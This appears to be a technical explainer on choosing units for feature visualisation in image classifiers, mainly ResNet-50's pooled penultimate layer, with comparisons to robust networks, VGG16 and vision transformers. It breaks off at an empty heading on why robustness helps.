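# Choosing units of analysis for feature visualisation in convolutional networks

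## Convolutional networks and the parts that can be visualised

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a trained image-recognition network responds to. A researcher picks a part of the network, called the *unit*, finds or makes images that produce a high value in it, and looks at what those images show. The literature uses the word "unit" loosely. The textbook chapter *Learned Features*, for example, uses it for single neurons, filters, layers and class outputs.

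*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the approach to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. With an artificial network, the experimenter can usually read every internal value exactly, and can also compute how each value would change if any pixel changed.

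### One image through ResNet-50

A convolutional network turns an image into class scores through a stack of layers, most of which apply small learned filters. ResNet-50, a widely used example, has fifty layers of weights. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

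The input is a square crop, 224 pixels on a side, with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides 64 filters across the crop in steps of two pixels. Each filter covers a 7 by 7 patch. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products to get one number, which is high where the patch resembles the filter. Each filter therefore produces a 112 by 112 grid of numbers, called its *feature map*, and each learned filter is called a *channel*. After a rescaling step, a rectified linear function (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid to 56 by 56.

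Sixteen blocks of three convolutions follow. Each block computes a function $F$ of its input $x$, adds $x$ to the result, and applies a ReLU to the sum $F(x) + x$. He and colleagues added these shortcuts because very deep networks trained badly without them. Their plain 34-layer network made more errors than their plain 18-layer one, but with shortcuts the 34-layer network made fewer. The ReLU at the end of each block matters for visualisation because it prevents any activation in the last feature maps from being negative.

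| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
| Average pooling | none | 2,048 |
| Linear classifier | none | 1,000 class scores |

By the last block the network has traded almost all of its spatial detail for variety of filters. Write $A_k(i,j)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of the final 7 by 7 grid. Average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean:

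$$R_k(x) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j).$$

The 2,048 means form the *pooled representation* $R(x)$ of the image $x$, and each mean is one *coordinate*. A coordinate measures how much of a channel's pattern the image contains but not where, so a moderate response over the whole grid and a strong one in a single corner can give the same mean.

The class scores, or *logits*, are weighted sums of the coordinates plus a constant:

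$$S_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,R_k(x) + b_c.$$

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the same relation with a sum instead of the mean and without the constant. Using the sum only rescales the weights, and they report that the constant has little or no effect on classification performance. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

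Everything before the logits thus produces 2,048 numbers that a plain linear classifier can work on. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) follows the standard convention and calls the layer that outputs them *penultimate*, because it is the last one before the class scores. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) counts the softmax as the final layer, so it uses "penultimate" for the logits. A "penultimate" unit in that paper is therefore a class score and not a pooled coordinate.

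### Searching for an image and making one

Suppose the weights are fixed after training. Let $a(x)$ stand for all the activations that image $x$ produces, and let $g$ be a function that picks out the unit of interest. Feature visualisation then looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X}\; g(a(x)),$$

the image in some set $X$ for which the unit's value is highest. The two main routes differ in what they take $X$ to be.

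In a dataset search, $X$ is a finite collection of real images. The researcher runs every image through the network, ranks the images by the unit's value and inspects the top of the list. Nguyen and colleagues describe inspecting the top nine as common practice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used images that the network had not seen in training. A search always returns natural images and can also show ones that activate the unit only moderately, but natural images contain many things at once. If the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, as in an example from *Learned Features*, the list doesn't show whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the pair.

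The other route, *activation maximisation*, lets $X$ contain any image at all and builds one to order. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and defined it as a search over all inputs of a fixed overall size:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho}\; h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$ and $\theta$ the trained weights. The size limit matters. A first-layer unit, before its ReLU, is a linear function of the pixels, so doubling the contrast of an image that excites it roughly doubles the response, and without a limit there would be no best image. With the limit, the best image for such a unit is a scaled copy of its own filter.

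For deeper units no formula gives the answer, and the image has to be improved step by step. The procedure starts from random noise or from a photograph. A forward pass gives the unit's current value, and a backward pass gives the derivative of that value with respect to every pixel. The pixels then move a small distance in the direction that raises the value:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial g(a(x_t))}{\partial x_t},$$

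with $\eta$ the step size. These steps repeat until the value stops rising or a preset number of steps has passed. Network training uses the same derivatives the other way round, adjusting the weights while the images stay as they are. The problem is not convex, so the result is a local maximum and may depend on the starting image.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. This is the main reason to synthesise images when a large dataset is available. However, a synthesised image may not resemble any input the network will receive. In ordinary networks, unconstrained optimisation mostly produces noise-like patterns, so practitioners usually constrain it. Optimisation also tends to return a single extreme example, whereas searching a dataset returns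 many.

### The units and their objectives

Choosing a unit means choosing $g$. Let $a_{ijk}(x)$ be the activation at position $(i,j)$ in channel $k$ of some layer, and let $v$ be a list of weights, one per coordinate of the pooled representation.

| Unit | Quantity to maximise | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron at one position | $a_{ijk}(x)$ | Which pattern excites this filter at this place in the image? |
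| Channel | $\sum_{i,j} a_{ijk}(x)$ | Which pattern excites this filter, wherever it occurs? |
| Whole layer | $\sum_{i,j,k} a_{ijk}(x)^2$ | Which patterns excite the layer as a whole? |
| Class logit | $S_c(x)$ | What raises the score of class $c$? |
| Class probability | $e^{S_c(x)} / \sum_{d} e^{S_{d}(x)}$ | What favours class $c$ over the other classes? |
| Direction | $\langle R(x), v \rangle = \sum_k v_k R_k(x)$ | Which pattern excites this combination of coordinates? |

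Single neurons are the finest unit of analysis, but there are too many to inspect individually. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 alone has 7 × 7 × 2,048, or 100,352. The 49 neurons in each channel apply the same filter at different positions, so inspecting them separately mostly shows the same pattern in 49 places. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. In the last convolutional layer, this objective is 49 times the pooled coordinate $R_k$, so maximising one also maximises the other. Engstrom and colleagues maximise $R_k$ directly, starting from an image $x_0$ and looking for the change $\delta$ that makes $R_k(x_0 + \delta)$ largest.

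DeepDream, a Google method known for its dream-like pictures, uses the whole-layer objective. Much of the effect comes from squaring the activations. The derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the derivative of $a$, so neurons that are already active have the most influence on the pixels, and a starting photograph fills up with exaggerated versions of whatever it faintly resembled. The objective is of little use for understanding any particular filter.

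To visualise a class, most authors maximise its logit rather than its probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised $S_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$, whose second term penalises extreme pixel values. They avoided the probability because an image can raise it by lowering the scores of other classes without looking any more like class $c$, and when they tried it the pictures were poor. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits but are less sure why; the softmax may be harder to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues make a case for the probability. An image made to maximise the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is particular to hartebeest. Maximising the probability favours the features that separate the two. Both targets are reasonable, but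 a logit picture should be read as evidence for a class and not as what distinguishes it from other classes.

Several of the table's other rows are special cases of the last one, a direction $v$. If $v$ has a one in place $k$ and zeros elsewhere, the direction is coordinate $k$. If $v$ is the list of classifier weights for class $c$, the direction is that class's logit, apart from the constant $b_c$, which doesn't affect which image maximises the logit. These are all directions in one 2,048-dimensional space, which contains infinitely many others. Researchers disagree about whether to favour the coordinate axes, partly because a layer may encode more patterns than it has coordinates, a hypothesis called superposition.

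A direction can also have negative weights, and the search then favours images that keep the corresponding coordinates low. The simplest case is minimising a single unit. *Learned Features* shows a unit of Inception V1 that activates most strongly for wheels and whose most negative response, measured before the ReLU, is to something that appears to have eyes. The pooled coordinates of ResNet-50 cannot fall below zero, so they have no negative response to visualise.

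### Early history

Erhan and colleagues first used activation maximisation in 2009 on deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders, two kinds of non-convolutional network that learn without labels. They trained these on handwritten digits and patches of natural images 12 pixels square. To their surprise, most of their nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit, but this did not hold for patches 20 pixels square. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, searched ImageNet for the nine strongest activations of a feature map and projected each one back to pixels with a network that runs the layers in reverse. Corners and colour edges appeared in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. In the same year Simonyan and colleagues applied activation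 maximisation to an ImageNet classifier, to their knowledge for the first time. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added new constraints on the image because earlier results had been hard to recognise. In 2017 Olah and colleagues set out the available objectives together and published a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1. The basic objective has changed little since. Zhu and Cangelosi used it in 2025 on a later version of ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, which does not have this stack of convolutions.

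### Ordinary and adversarial training

What a unit responds to depends on the weights, and therefore on how somebody trained the network. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over images $x$ and their labels $y$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where the loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

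In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described a weakness in networks trained this way. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network, classified all the altered pictures as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Such altered inputs are called *adversarial examples*. The search for them closely resembles activation maximisation, because both follow derivatives back to the pixels to raise some output, but an adversarial attack starts from a real image, aims for an error and stays close to the original image.

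*Adversarial training* builds that attack into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The objective is to find the weights that keep the loss low even after the worst change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ to each image. The inner maximisation attacks the current network. Mądry and colleagues carry it out by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss and moves the image back inside the permitted range if the step has left it. The outer minimisation then updates the weights using the altered image instead of the original. The attack is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change, but their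 tests were encouraging. When they restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images, the final losses lay close together, with no outliers.

A network trained in this way is called a *robust network*, although its robustness is only partial. The best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classified 46 per cent of images correctly under their strongest attacks. Researchers also have to specify the permitted changes in advance. Mądry and colleagues limited how much any single pixel value could change, whereas Engstrom and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

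Engstrom and colleagues trained ordinary and robust ResNet-50s on ImageNet and on a restricted version of it. The architecture is the same, so both kinds of network have 2,048 pooled coordinates, and the same kinds of unit are available in each. But training does not tie coordinate 500 of one network to coordinate 500 of the other, so a fair comparison has to look at many coordinates from each.

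## Why the pooled penultimate layer is a common target

Engstrom and colleagues visualised coordinates of the pooled layer in both ordinary and robust networks. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used the same layer of a robust ResNet-50 to get a list of visual attributes for ImageNet photographs. In ordinary networks, the layer often gives poor pictures. It appeals mostly because it is one averaging step above the last feature maps and one weighted sum below the class scores.

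### A fixed weight for every class

Putting the pooling formula into the formula for the logits gives

$$S_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)}_{R_k(x)}.$$

ResNet-50 has about two million weights $w_{ck}$ (1,000 × 2,048), which are the same for every image. If coordinate $k$ rises by 0.1, the score of class $c$ changes by $0.1\,w_{ck}$, whatever the values of the other coordinates. Someone who knows what a coordinate responds to can therefore read its effect on all 1,000 class scores from these weights.

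A single weight can mislead, though, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. For two classes $c$ and $d$, the softmax gives

$$\log\frac{P_c}{P_d} = S_c - S_d = \sum_k (w_{ck} - w_{dk})\,R_k(x) + b_c - b_d.$$

A coordinate with a weight of 0.5 for both hartebeest and impala raises both scores equally, so it does not help distinguish the two. Adding the same number to a coordinate's weight for every class would not change any probability. A weight of 0.5 is therefore high or low only relative to the same coordinate's weights for other classes.

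Units in earlier layers have no fixed weights of this kind. In GoogLeNet, the last group of convolutional layers, 5b, has a linear relation to the logits, but earlier groups do not. For those earlier groups, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) approximates the effect of the activations $h$ at a position on a class logit $S_c$ by multiplying them by the derivative of the logit with respect to them, $h \cdot \nabla_h S_c$. The same activations can give different values in different photographs because the derivative depends on the rest of the image. In the early layers, the values are very small and the top-ranked classes are fairly arbitrary.

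The pooled vector is also useful outside the task that produced it. In a simple form of transfer learning, an engineer can replace the 1,000-class classifier with a new linear one, fitted to $R(x)$ for new categories. Zhou and colleagues did this on eight benchmarks of scenes, objects and human activities. Pooled features from GoogLeNet, and from their modified version of it, clearly outperformed features from a fully connected layer of AlexNet. Singla and colleagues computed the coordinates with their robust network and used them to describe the images that a different, ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified. As long as the original network stays frozen, a coordinate responds to the same patterns in every application, so it needs to be interpreted only once.

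Pooled activations are also easier to store and search, because pooling cuts the description of an image from 100,352 numbers to 2,048. At four bytes per number, the pooled vectors for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images take up about 10 gigabytes, compared with roughly 500 for the full maps. Researchers can then find the top images for any coordinate by sorting one column of a table.

### How far pooling removes position

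*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed replacing the fully connected layers that ended most networks at the time with global average pooling. The last convolutional layer produced one feature map per class, and the mean of each map went directly to the softmax. Lin and colleagues expected less overfitting, because averaging has no weights to learn, whereas a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every input to every unit. They also expected less sensitivity to an object's position, because the average "sums out the spatial information", and argued that each map could be read as a confidence map for its class. On CIFAR-10, test error was 10.41 per cent with pooling, 11.59 per cent with a fully connected layer, and 10.88 per cent with a fully connected layer and dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training.

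ResNet-50 keeps the pooling but puts a linear classifier between 2,048 maps and 1,000 classes. Training therefore no longer assigns any channel to a class, so researchers have to find out what each channel responds to.

Average pooling discards position within each channel, because moving an activation elsewhere in the feature map leaves the channel's mean unchanged. The pooled vector as a whole can still encode position, since different channels can respond in different parts of the image. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this by placing a CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and training a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The network ended in average pooling, with one channel per cell, so the pooled means were its only output. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 grids. In a second network,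 the pooled channels were shuffled at random before a linear classifier, and accuracy on the 7 by 7 grid fell to 21.4 per cent.

A channel can favour one place even though a convolution applies the same filter everywhere. Earlier studies traced much of this effect to padding, the border of zeros that networks usually add around a feature map, which lets filters detect how close they are to an edge. The zeros are not essential, since Islam and colleagues got the same perfect accuracy with borders that copied or mirrored the image.

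Their main experiment trained networks to report location, which ImageNet classifiers are not directly trained to do. But they also recovered positions from networks that other researchers had trained for classification and segmentation. When they shifted ImageNet pictures by up to eight pixels, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept the same answer only 89.5 per cent of the time. A coordinate that seems to respond to grass may therefore respond mainly to grass along the bottom of the picture. This can be seen in the feature maps before pooling, but not in the coordinate's value alone.

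### What the gradient rewards

Since the channel objective in the last convolutional layer is 49 times $R_k$, the same image maximises both. The factor matters only when the objective has a second term. For instance, maximising $\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) - \lambda\|x\|^2$ is equivalent to maximising $R_k - (\lambda/49)\|x\|^2$, so a penalty tuned for one version is far too strong or too weak for the other.

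The derivative shows what kind of image this objective favours. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac{1}{49} \quad\text{for every } (i,j), \qquad \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial A_k(i,j)}{\partial x}.$$

Average pooling gives every position equal weight. Suppose a dog's ear in an image produces an activation of 5 at one position. Adding a second ear that produces 5 elsewhere raises the pooled coordinate exactly as much as strengthening the first from 5 to 10. When a filter's response is hard to increase further in one place, it is easier to raise the mean by filling the image with copies of the feature.

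Repetition in the picture is therefore partly a product of the objective, so an image full of eyes is poor evidence that a channel prefers many eyes to one. The appendix to Olah and colleagues' *Feature Visualization* describes the channel pictures for an early GoogLeNet layer as a tiling, because each neuron there responds to only a small patch. For deeper and more complex layers, it suggests trying the single-neuron objective, which removes the reward for copies elsewhere. In ResNet-50, one can do this by maximising $A_k$ at one central position instead of $R_k$.

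Because of the final ReLU, positions do not always contribute equally to the gradient. Where a channel's input to the ReLU is negative, the activation and its derivative are both zero, so that position contributes nothing. If the input is negative at all 49 positions, the whole gradient is zero. Ascent cannot start from such an image, so the researcher has to choose another starting image or maximise the value before the ReLU.

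### Mapping a class score back to positions

Because pooling and classification are both sums, their order can be swapped. Adding over channels first and positions second gives

$$S_c(x) = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,A_k(i,j).$$

Zhou and colleagues call $M_c$ the *class activation map*. Apart from the constant $b_c$, it divides the score exactly among the 49 positions. Enlarging it to the size of the image shows which regions raise or lower the score. In their examples, the map for "briard", a breed of dog, highlights the head, and the map for "barbell" highlights the plates. On one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the rounded top and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

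To test whether these maps locate objects, they drew a box around the largest connected region where each map exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum. The network had been trained with class labels but no boxes. Given five guesses per image, their modified GoogLeNet failed to name and locate the object in 43.0 per cent of validation images, compared with 50.55 per cent for an earlier method based on pixel derivatives. With a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, the error on the test set fell to 37.1 per cent, close to the 34.2 per cent of an AlexNet trained with boxes.

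So the positions indicate where things are, although the maps are coarse. Each cell of the last grid responds to an area of the image much larger than the cell. The score divides exactly among the grid cells, but the pixels directly beneath a bright cell may not have caused its response.

The same regrouping gives any direction $v$ in the pooled layer a spatial map, $\sum_k v_k A_k(i,j)$. For a single coordinate $k$, this map is the feature map $A_k$, which researchers use as a heatmap when they interpret that unit.

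### What the average loses

Suppose that for one photograph a channel's final map has the value 9.8 at one position and 0 at the other 48, while for another photograph it has 0.2 everywhere. Both maps average to 0.2, since 9.8/49 = 0.2, so both contribute $0.2\,w_{ck}$ to the score of every class $c$, even though the first image may show one small, clear instance of the pattern and the second only a faint trace of it throughout.

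Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each map, would separate these two images but would miss other differences. Stergiou, Poppe and Kalliatakis (2021), in *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool*, propose a weighted average between the two:

$$\tilde{a} = \sum_i \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}\,a_i.$$

In SoftPool, large activations dominate, but every activation keeps some influence. SoftPool was designed to shrink feature maps within a network, and replacing ResNet-50's original pooling with it raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.15 to 77.35 per cent. The three pooling rules compare as follows when applied to whole 7 by 7 maps.

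| Final feature map | Average | Maximum | SoftPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 0.2 | 9.8 | 9.77 |
| 0.2 at every position | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9.8 at two positions, 0 elsewhere | 0.4 | 9.8 | 9.79 |

The last row shows the advantage of averaging, since a second instance of the pattern doubles the mean but doesn't change the maximum. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling therefore encourages a network to respond to the full extent of an object, whereas with max pooling the most distinctive part is enough. Their experiment supports this only mildly. A GoogLeNet with max pooling classified about as well as one with average pooling (35.6 against 35.0 per cent error) and located objects slightly worse (57.78 against 56.40 per cent error with a single guess). Synthesised images should differ too, because under max pooling the gradient flows through only the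 strongest position and a second copy of the pattern doesn't raise the activation.

The choice also affects which images rank highest in a dataset search. A map with the value 3 everywhere pools to 3, while a map with only one active position would need a value of 147 there to match it. Ranking images by a pooled coordinate therefore favours close-ups and textures that fill the frame, and a channel that responds strongly to small objects may have misleading top images. A researcher who has kept the feature maps can easily check for this by also ranking images by the maximum of the map.

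Two images can also have nearly the same pooled vector without looking alike. Engstrom and colleagues took pairs of unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of one until its vector $R(x)$ almost matched that of the other. In ordinary networks the adjusted photograph tended to look nearly the same as before, while in robust networks it came to resemble the other photograph. The vector contains everything the classifier uses, but in an ordinary network it can be a poor description of what a person would see.

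### Pictures from middle layers are easier to read

A more serious objection to the penultimate layer is about the pictures themselves. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers every channel in nine groups of GoogLeNet layers, from 3a to 5b, and comments on each group.

| Layers | What the channels respond to | Comment in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | Textures | Increasingly complex, but very local |
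| 4a | Bookshelves, dog eyes, birds, text | Large jump in complexity; first parts of objects |
| 4b | Billiard balls, trees, architecture | More context, such as trees in front of sky |
| 4c | Palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes, houses | Recommended place to start |
| 4d | Dog snouts, primates, snake heads | Some neurons react to several unrelated things |
| 4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros | Many react to several things, usually similar in appearance |
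| 5a | Candles, balls, brass instruments | Harder to interpret, though often still specific |
| 5b | Few recognisable subjects | "mostly nonsensical collages" |

GoogLeNet pools layer 5b to get its penultimate vector, so this layer has the simplest relation to the class scores. But its channels are the least readable, and Olah and colleagues doubt that its neurons correspond to meaningful ideas at all. They could still identify some subjects there, but usually only by combining several synthesised images with photographs from the dataset.

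*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* suggests why depth might have this effect. In layer 4c of the same network, sand and water are separate, and both contribute to the class "sandbar". In 5b the two seem to have fused into one activation. The evidence for "fireboat" in 4d consists of windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. Middle layers represent parts that many classes share, while the last layers correspond more closely to the classes. Visualising a unit that combines everything useful for a class could easily produce a collage. However, the atlases show averages of many activation vectors rather than individual channels, and their images for 5b include recognisable bowls and cups. The difficulty with 5b may therefore come partly from visualising one channel at a time.

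The appendix's weight as evidence is debatable because it records the impressions of a few specialists looking at one ordinary network, without a count or a blind test. Readers can, however, inspect every channel for themselves. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that maximising a pooled coordinate in ordinary ResNet-50s often gave meaningless images, but in their robust networks the same objective produced recognisable patterns without any added constraints. The objection is therefore strong for ordinary networks and much weaker for robust ones. Someone who wants to know which visual patterns an ordinary network has learned will do better with a layer such as 4c, although its links to the classes are only approximate. Someone who wants to explain a particular score has more reason to use the pooled layer despite the objection.

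### VGG16 has no pooled layer

Much of the case for the penultimate layer depends on the architecture. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG16, whose convolutional part ends with max pooling over 2 by 2 windows, which produces a 7 by 7 grid of 512 channels. The network then passes all 25,088 numbers to a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, followed by a second layer of 4,096 units and the 1,000 class scores. The first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights, roughly three-quarters of the network's 138 million.

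The penultimate layer of VGG16 is the second set of 4,096 units. As with a pooled layer, each unit has a fixed weight for every class, and a new classifier can use the layer for another task. But the layer lacks the properties that come from averaging over positions. The first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 positions, so a penultimate unit can respond to fur in the top left corner and to wheels in the bottom right. The unit has no feature map of its own to serve as a heatmap, its gradient does not treat positions equally, and the class score doesn't split into a map over the image.

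Simonyan and Zisserman did give these units a spatial map. For testing, they treated the first fully connected layer as a 7 by 7 convolution and the other two as 1 by 1 convolutions, so the network could slide over a larger image. A 384-pixel square image reaches the first fully connected layer as a 12 by 12 grid and leaves it as a 6 by 6 grid. But each cell in the smaller grid summarises a window about as large as the standard 224-pixel input, so the map does little to show which part of an object matters. A 224-pixel image produces only one cell.

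To get class activation maps from VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace its fully connected layers with a 1,024-channel convolutional layer, average pooling and a new classifier, then train the result further on ImageNet. Its classification error rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and fell to 44.9 per cent when they added two more convolutional layers. The maps accurately describe the modified networks but can't explain the original networks' decisions.

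### The class token in vision transformers

A vision transformer has no stack of convolutions to pool. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and turn each into a vector, called a token. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens, and in the Base model each has 768 entries. The network adds one more, the *class token*, which starts from learned values and not from any part of the image. In each block, an attention step lets every token take in information from all the others, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last block $L$, the image representation is

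$$y = \mathrm{LN}(z_L^0),$$

where $z_L^0$ is the final state of the class token and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales its entries. After fine-tuning, a single linear layer turns $y$ into class scores, so $y$ takes the place of the pooled representation.

Each of the 768 coordinates of $y$ again has a fixed weight for every class. Unlike ResNet-50's coordinates, they can be negative, so both their positive and negative extremes can be visualised. Attention determines how much each patch contributes to $y$, and the proportions change from image to image, so a coordinate of $y$ is not the mean of any quantity over the image.

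Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, argue that the last block nevertheless learns something close to average pooling. They applied the classifier trained on the class token to individual patch tokens, without retraining it. It classified 75.75 per cent of ImageNet validation images correctly on average over patches, and 80.16 per cent with the best patch, compared with 84.20 per cent for the normal network. Nearly every patch token therefore holds information about the whole image by the end of the network. When they kept the class token out of the first eleven blocks and inserted it only in the twelfth, accuracy was still 78.61 per cent, which suggests that the class token gathers most of its information in that last block.

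Other evidence is less favourable to this reading. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on individual tokens performed very poorly in a model with a class token. This suggests that the class token plays a crucial role in gathering class information from the whole image, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues give it a relatively minor role until the last block. The same paper found very similar performance in transformers that average their tokens instead of using a class token. In those models, a coordinate is again a mean over positions.

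Something like class activation mapping also works in vision transformers. Training applies the class weights only to the final class token, but *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) applies the same weights to the image tokens of the last block and finds class information there. This information remains when the researchers block attention between the image tokens and the class token, so the image tokens do not simply copy it from the class token.

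Ghiasi and colleagues chose to visualise the hidden layer of the feed-forward network, which has 3,072 units. They maximised one entry summed over all patches, the counterpart of the channel objective, and compared several places to apply it. The hidden layer gave clear pictures, while the 768-entry vectors inside the attention step gave noisy ones in which early and deep layers looked much the same. The researchers suspect that 768 entries have to represent too many concepts at once, while the wider layer can keep them apart. Even in the last block, a linear layer, an addition and the final normalisation lie between the hidden units and the classifier, so these units lack the fixed class weights that make a pooled coordinate convenient.

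## Synthesising an image for one coordinate

Engstrom and colleagues make a picture for coordinate $k$ of the pooled layer by running gradient ascent on $R_k$ with almost nothing added. They apply the same procedure to ordinary and robust ResNet-50s, so any difference between the pictures must come from the weights.

### Two hundred steps from a seed image

1. Choose a seed image $x_0$, which can be random noise, a plain grey square or a photograph.
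2. Compute the gradient $g_t = \partial R_k/\partial x$ at the current image $x_t$, with one entry for each of the 150,528 pixel values.
3. Divide the gradient by its Euclidean length and move the image a distance $\eta$ in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set. If the image has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from the seed, shrink the change to length $\varepsilon$, and clip any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
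5. Return to step 2 until the preset number of steps runs out.

With $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_t + \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right).$$

Dividing the gradient by its norm gives every step the same length before projection, however steeply the coordinate responds. Gradients in two networks can differ greatly in size, and normalising them lets the image move up to the same distance in both. It also removes the factor of 49 between the gradients of the pooled coordinate and the channel sum. The division fails only where the gradient is exactly zero, as it is when the channel is inactive at all 49 positions.

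Engstrom and colleagues use 200 steps of size 1 and a radius $\varepsilon$ of 1,000. The radius has no effect, because two 224 by 224 colour images with values from 0 to 1 differ by at most $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$, the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. The number of steps does limit the result, since 200 steps of length 1 can move an image at most 200 from its seed. That is just enough to reach any image from a mid-grey seed, because none is more than 194 away, but some images are too far from a photographic seed to reach.

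Taking fewer steps than these settings specify, or choosing a radius well below 200, can therefore help keep the seed recognisable. Engstrom and colleagues add a feature to a photograph while preserving its content by stopping as soon as the chosen coordinate is larger than all the others. They use one coordinate to add stripes to photographs and another to add red limbs.

### What ordinary and robust networks give

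Ascent increases $R_k$ in both kinds of network. In ordinary ones, it is easy to find an image with a high value of $R_k$, but the image often still looks like the seed. Where it has visibly changed, the new patterns are abstract and hard to make out. One possible reason is that the steps point in unrelated directions. Two hundred such steps would move an image only about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ from the seed, or 0.04 per pixel value on average, which is barely visible. Steps in nearly the same direction would move it more than ten times as far.

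In robust networks, recognisable patterns appear without any regularisation, and maximising a given coordinate produces the same kind of pattern from different photographs and from noise. This agreement matters because activation maximisation finds only local maxima, so a single result would reveal little about the coordinate if each starting image led to a different pattern. For two randomly chosen coordinates, Engstrom and colleagues also show the test photographs with the three highest and three lowest values, and the synthesised pattern appears in those with the highest.

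These comparisons are all visual. The figures show randomly chosen coordinates as well as selected ones, which guards against the worst cherry-picking, but they include no count of how many of the 2,048 coordinates produce recognisable images and no ratings from people who did not know which network made each picture. The contrast in the published images is obvious, but how far it extends across the layer is less certain.

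### Why robustness might have this effect

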